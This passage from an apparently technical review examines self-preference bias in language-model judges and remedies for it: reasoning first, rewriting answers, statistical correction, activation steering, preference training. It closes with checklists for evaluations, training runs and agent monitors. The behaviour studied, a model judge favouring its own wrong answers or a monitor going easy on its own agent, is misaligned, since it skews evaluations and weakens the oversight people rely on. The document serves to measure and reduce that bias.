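The measure improves on a raw rate, but it still includes any preference the judge has for its own style. It also counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, so a prompt that made the judge less consistent between orders would shrink the measured bias without making the judge fairer.

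The prompt was not tested on judges that underrate their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it simply lowers votes for the judge's own answer, it would make those judges worse.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

When Chen and colleagues let judges reason step by step before choosing, harmful self-preference fell. On MATH500, it dropped from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 59.5% to 27.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The effect was weaker on factual questions. On MMLU, harmful self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48.1% to 41.2%.

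Models trained for long reasoning, which DeepSeek had made from the same Qwen and Llama bases, chose their own wrong answers even less often on MATH500, at 34.6% for the 32B model. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because these are different models judging different mistakes of their own. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean more correct verdicts, because the judges could declare a tie, which counts as not choosing their own answer.

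Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with the proxy control for five judges on three datasets, and called the results relatively inconsistent. Putting their figures with and without reasoning side by side shows why:

| Judge and dataset | Harmful, without (%) | Harmful, with (%) | Excess, without (points) | Excess, with (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 68.2 | 23.3 | 9.7 |
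| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 67.6 | 69.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 46.0 | 0.3 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 35.7 | 45.9 | −2.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MBPP+ | 38.7 | 26.8 | 9.0 | 4.1 |

On MMLU, reasoning raised harmful self-preference for four of the five judges but lowered its excess over the rate for wrong proxies for all five. Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers slightly more often, while its rate for wrong proxies rose from about 42% to 58%, so it became fairer but less accurate. On MATH500, reasoning instead made Qwen2.5-14B harsher on other models' mistakes and more lenient towards its own.

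With reasoning, the excess moved closer to zero in nine of the 15 combinations of judge and dataset and further from zero in six. It fell in 11, but that count overstates the benefit because some of the falls went past zero. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was almost perfectly fair on MMLU without reasoning but marked itself down by 12.2 points with it. The comparison is also rough, because the tests with reasoning cover many more cases (591 instead of 58 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU).

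Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly. The evidence supports using reasoning to improve judgments on some tasks, especially mathematics, but not to make a judge impartial. Reasoning also uses many more tokens than a one-letter verdict.

### Changed text

If a judge favours its own answer because of how it is written, a developer can rewrite the answer before the judge sees it.

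#### Small edits

Mahbub and Feng's edit, which replaces two words with synonyms, needs only one extra call to an outside model, but the gains were small. When its own answer was wrong, Kimi-K2 chose the correct one 28.8% of the time before the edit and 32.2% after it.

They also checked what the edit did when the judge's answer was right. Over both kinds of pair, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell for Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's drop was the largest, at 2.80%, which is a problem because it was the strongest of the five main judges and the one a developer would most want to use.

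Reducing self-preference can hurt a strong judge's accuracy more than a weak judge's, because the strong judge's own answer is usually the better one. If an edit made DeepSeek-V3 5 points more accurate on the 34% of comparisons it lost but 6.8 points less accurate on the 66% it won, its overall accuracy would fall by 2.8 points.

The edits mattered much less when judges compared other models' answers, but without proxies this doesn't show that the judges had been favouring their own. On the same reading-comprehension test, Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B already picked their own wrong answers less often than the proxies. Getting these two models to vote for themselves less could make their verdicts more accurate while increasing their bias against their own work.

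#### Restyled code

For programs, Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder rewrite the judge's failing solution in a different idiom, and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. Llama-3.3-70B then picked the correct program over its own more often against five of six opponents. Against GPT-3.5, the rate at which it picked the correct program rose from 22.7% to 54.6%. Llama-3.1-70B improved against three opponents and stayed the same against the others.

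Hiding authorship can't explain all of this. Against GPT-3.5, Llama-3.3-70B recognised its own program 13.6% of the time before the rewrite and 14.3% after it. Against Llama-3.2-1B, it never recognised its own program before or after the rewrite, yet its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. The rewritten code may have been less familiar, or its fault may have been easier to see. Judging by the percentages, the comparisons also seem to have used very few programs, perhaps 22 for GPT-3.5 and six for Llama-3.2-1B.

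#### Removing the style altogether

A full rewrite should remove more of a model's style than small edits do, but whether it reduces self-preference more depends on which model rewrites which answer. Mahbub and Feng's judges picked their own wrong answers more often after paraphrasing the other model's answer, apparently because they then favored the answer they agreed with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the correct answer, since a judge may not restate an argument well if it judges the argument to be wrong.

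Chen, Wang and colleagues had an outside model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same new style, and got a better result. They left DeepSeek-V3 off the panel that supplied the reference labels. The table gives the judge's win rate for itself minus the panel's:

| Judge | New style | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
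| Llama-3.1-70B, before chat training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The two results are compatible. Chen, Wang and colleagues used everyday requests, where style can decide between two acceptable answers. Mahbub and Feng used questions with one right answer and looked at cases where the judge got the question wrong. Rewriting can remove a preference based on wording, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistake about which answer is right.

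Rewriting a whole answer is more likely to change its meaning than swapping in a synonym. To check that the meaning was preserved, Chen, Wang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the Llama-3.1-70B answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets overlapped. This check could miss a changed digit or a missing "not", which would hardly move an embedding but could make a right answer wrong. Rewriting is also unsuitable when the judge should assess style, as in an evaluation of persuasive writing, because it would remove the style being assessed.

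### A statistical correction

A developer who can't change the judge's verdicts can still correct the totals. They can use the regression described earlier to estimate how much the judge inflates the scores it gives itself, then subtract that amount from those scores.

This correction only works on averages. If a judge wrongly approves its own broken patch, lowering its average score afterwards doesn't reverse the approval. The correction also can't help a training run that only compares a model's answers with one another, because their order stays the same.

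The main danger is correcting scores on one kind of task with a bonus measured on another. If a judge overrates its own essays by 0.5 points and its own code by 0.1, a developer who subtracts the average of 0.3 from both leaves the essays 0.2 too high and the code 0.2 too low. Self-preference varies this much in practice, as GPT-5's ratios for programs and simple instructions showed.

Many measured biases are only a few percentage points, so detecting them requires precise estimates. Estimating a rate near 50% to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 labelled pairs. That would cost $12,000 at the PRIMEAPE labels' price of $5 a pair.

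### Changing the judge itself

With access to a model's parameters, a researcher can try to remove the preference from inside. Barzdukas and colleagues did this by activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it judges. Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's:

1. Sort the verdicts into three groups, using the panel's choices as reference labels: unearned votes for itself, earned votes for itself, and correct votes for GPT-3.5.
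2. Make a vector. One method subtracts the average internal activity during biased verdicts from the average during unbiased ones. The other adjusts a vector until adding it makes the judge vote for GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own.
3. Add a small multiple of the vector at a middle layer and ask for the verdicts again.

As an alternative, they trained the judge on the panel's choices with direct preference optimization. The table shows the share of votes that each method reversed. An ideal remedy would reverse every unearned vote and nothing else:

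| Method | Unearned votes for itself | Earned votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Barzdukas and colleagues emphasise the 97% figure, though they also say that the vectors are unstable on correct votes. A judge that always voted against itself would reverse 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors come close to that. They seem to make the judge pick the other summary, whether or not it is better. The construction of the adjusted vector supports this interpretation, because the correct vote was for GPT-3.5 in every case used to make it.

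Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 30 are unearned votes for itself, 40 are earned votes for itself and 30 are correct votes for the other model, so that 70 are right. With authors hidden, the averaged vector would leave about 57 right and the adjusted vector about 65. Preference training would leave about 78. It corrected the fewest unearned votes of the three methods, but on these invented proportions it is the only one that improves the judge. It may have had an unfair advantage, however, because the researchers trained it on examples from all three groups and may have tested it on some of the same ones.

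Even reversing 97% of the votes the panel called unearned may not be an improvement. People agreed with the panel on only 43.8% of those votes, so the reversals could have moved the judge away from human preferences more often than towards them. The study also had no proxy control. Roytburg and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later argued that remedies should target cases where the control shows a real excess of self-preference. Otherwise a vector may be removing noise.

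Steering takes little compute to run, and the adjusted vector took only 20 training steps. But it needs open weights, and this test covers only one small judge, one opponent and one kind of text. A developer could probably do better by including earned votes when making the vector and penalising any change to them.

Training two models on the same data can also reduce self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. Llama's bias fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The shared training probably makes the models' answers and standards more similar, so each model has less reason to favor its own answers. It could also give both models the same preferences, and it doesn't help someone who has to compare finished models as they are.

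### A checklist

For an evaluation:

- Use tests or an answer key for every part of the task that has one.
- Choose one set of judges for all contestants, with no close relatives of a contestant or of the model that wrote its training data.
- Hide names, and show every pair in both orders.
- Have people label a sample, and report how often they side with the panel when it disagrees with a judge.
- If a contestant has to judge, measure its excess self-preference and how often it picks its own right answers, both before and after any remedy.

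For a training run:

- Let tests decide first, and pick at random among answers that pass if the grader has no good reason to choose.
- Take the grader from a different family than the student and its teacher.
- Keep a fixed set of answers with known quality, by the student and by other models, and have the grader score it again after every round.
- Compare the winners with the rejected answers for length, format and stock phrases, and look for traits that spread without improving the results.

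For a monitor:

- Use a different model in a fresh conversation, with no label saying who acted.
- Test it on actions that the agent really produced, alongside equally bad actions by another model.
- Set the approval threshold from the share of bad actions it lets through and the share of good ones it blocks.
- Send an action to a person if a mistake would be hard to undo, and repeat the tests whenever the agent or the monitor changes.
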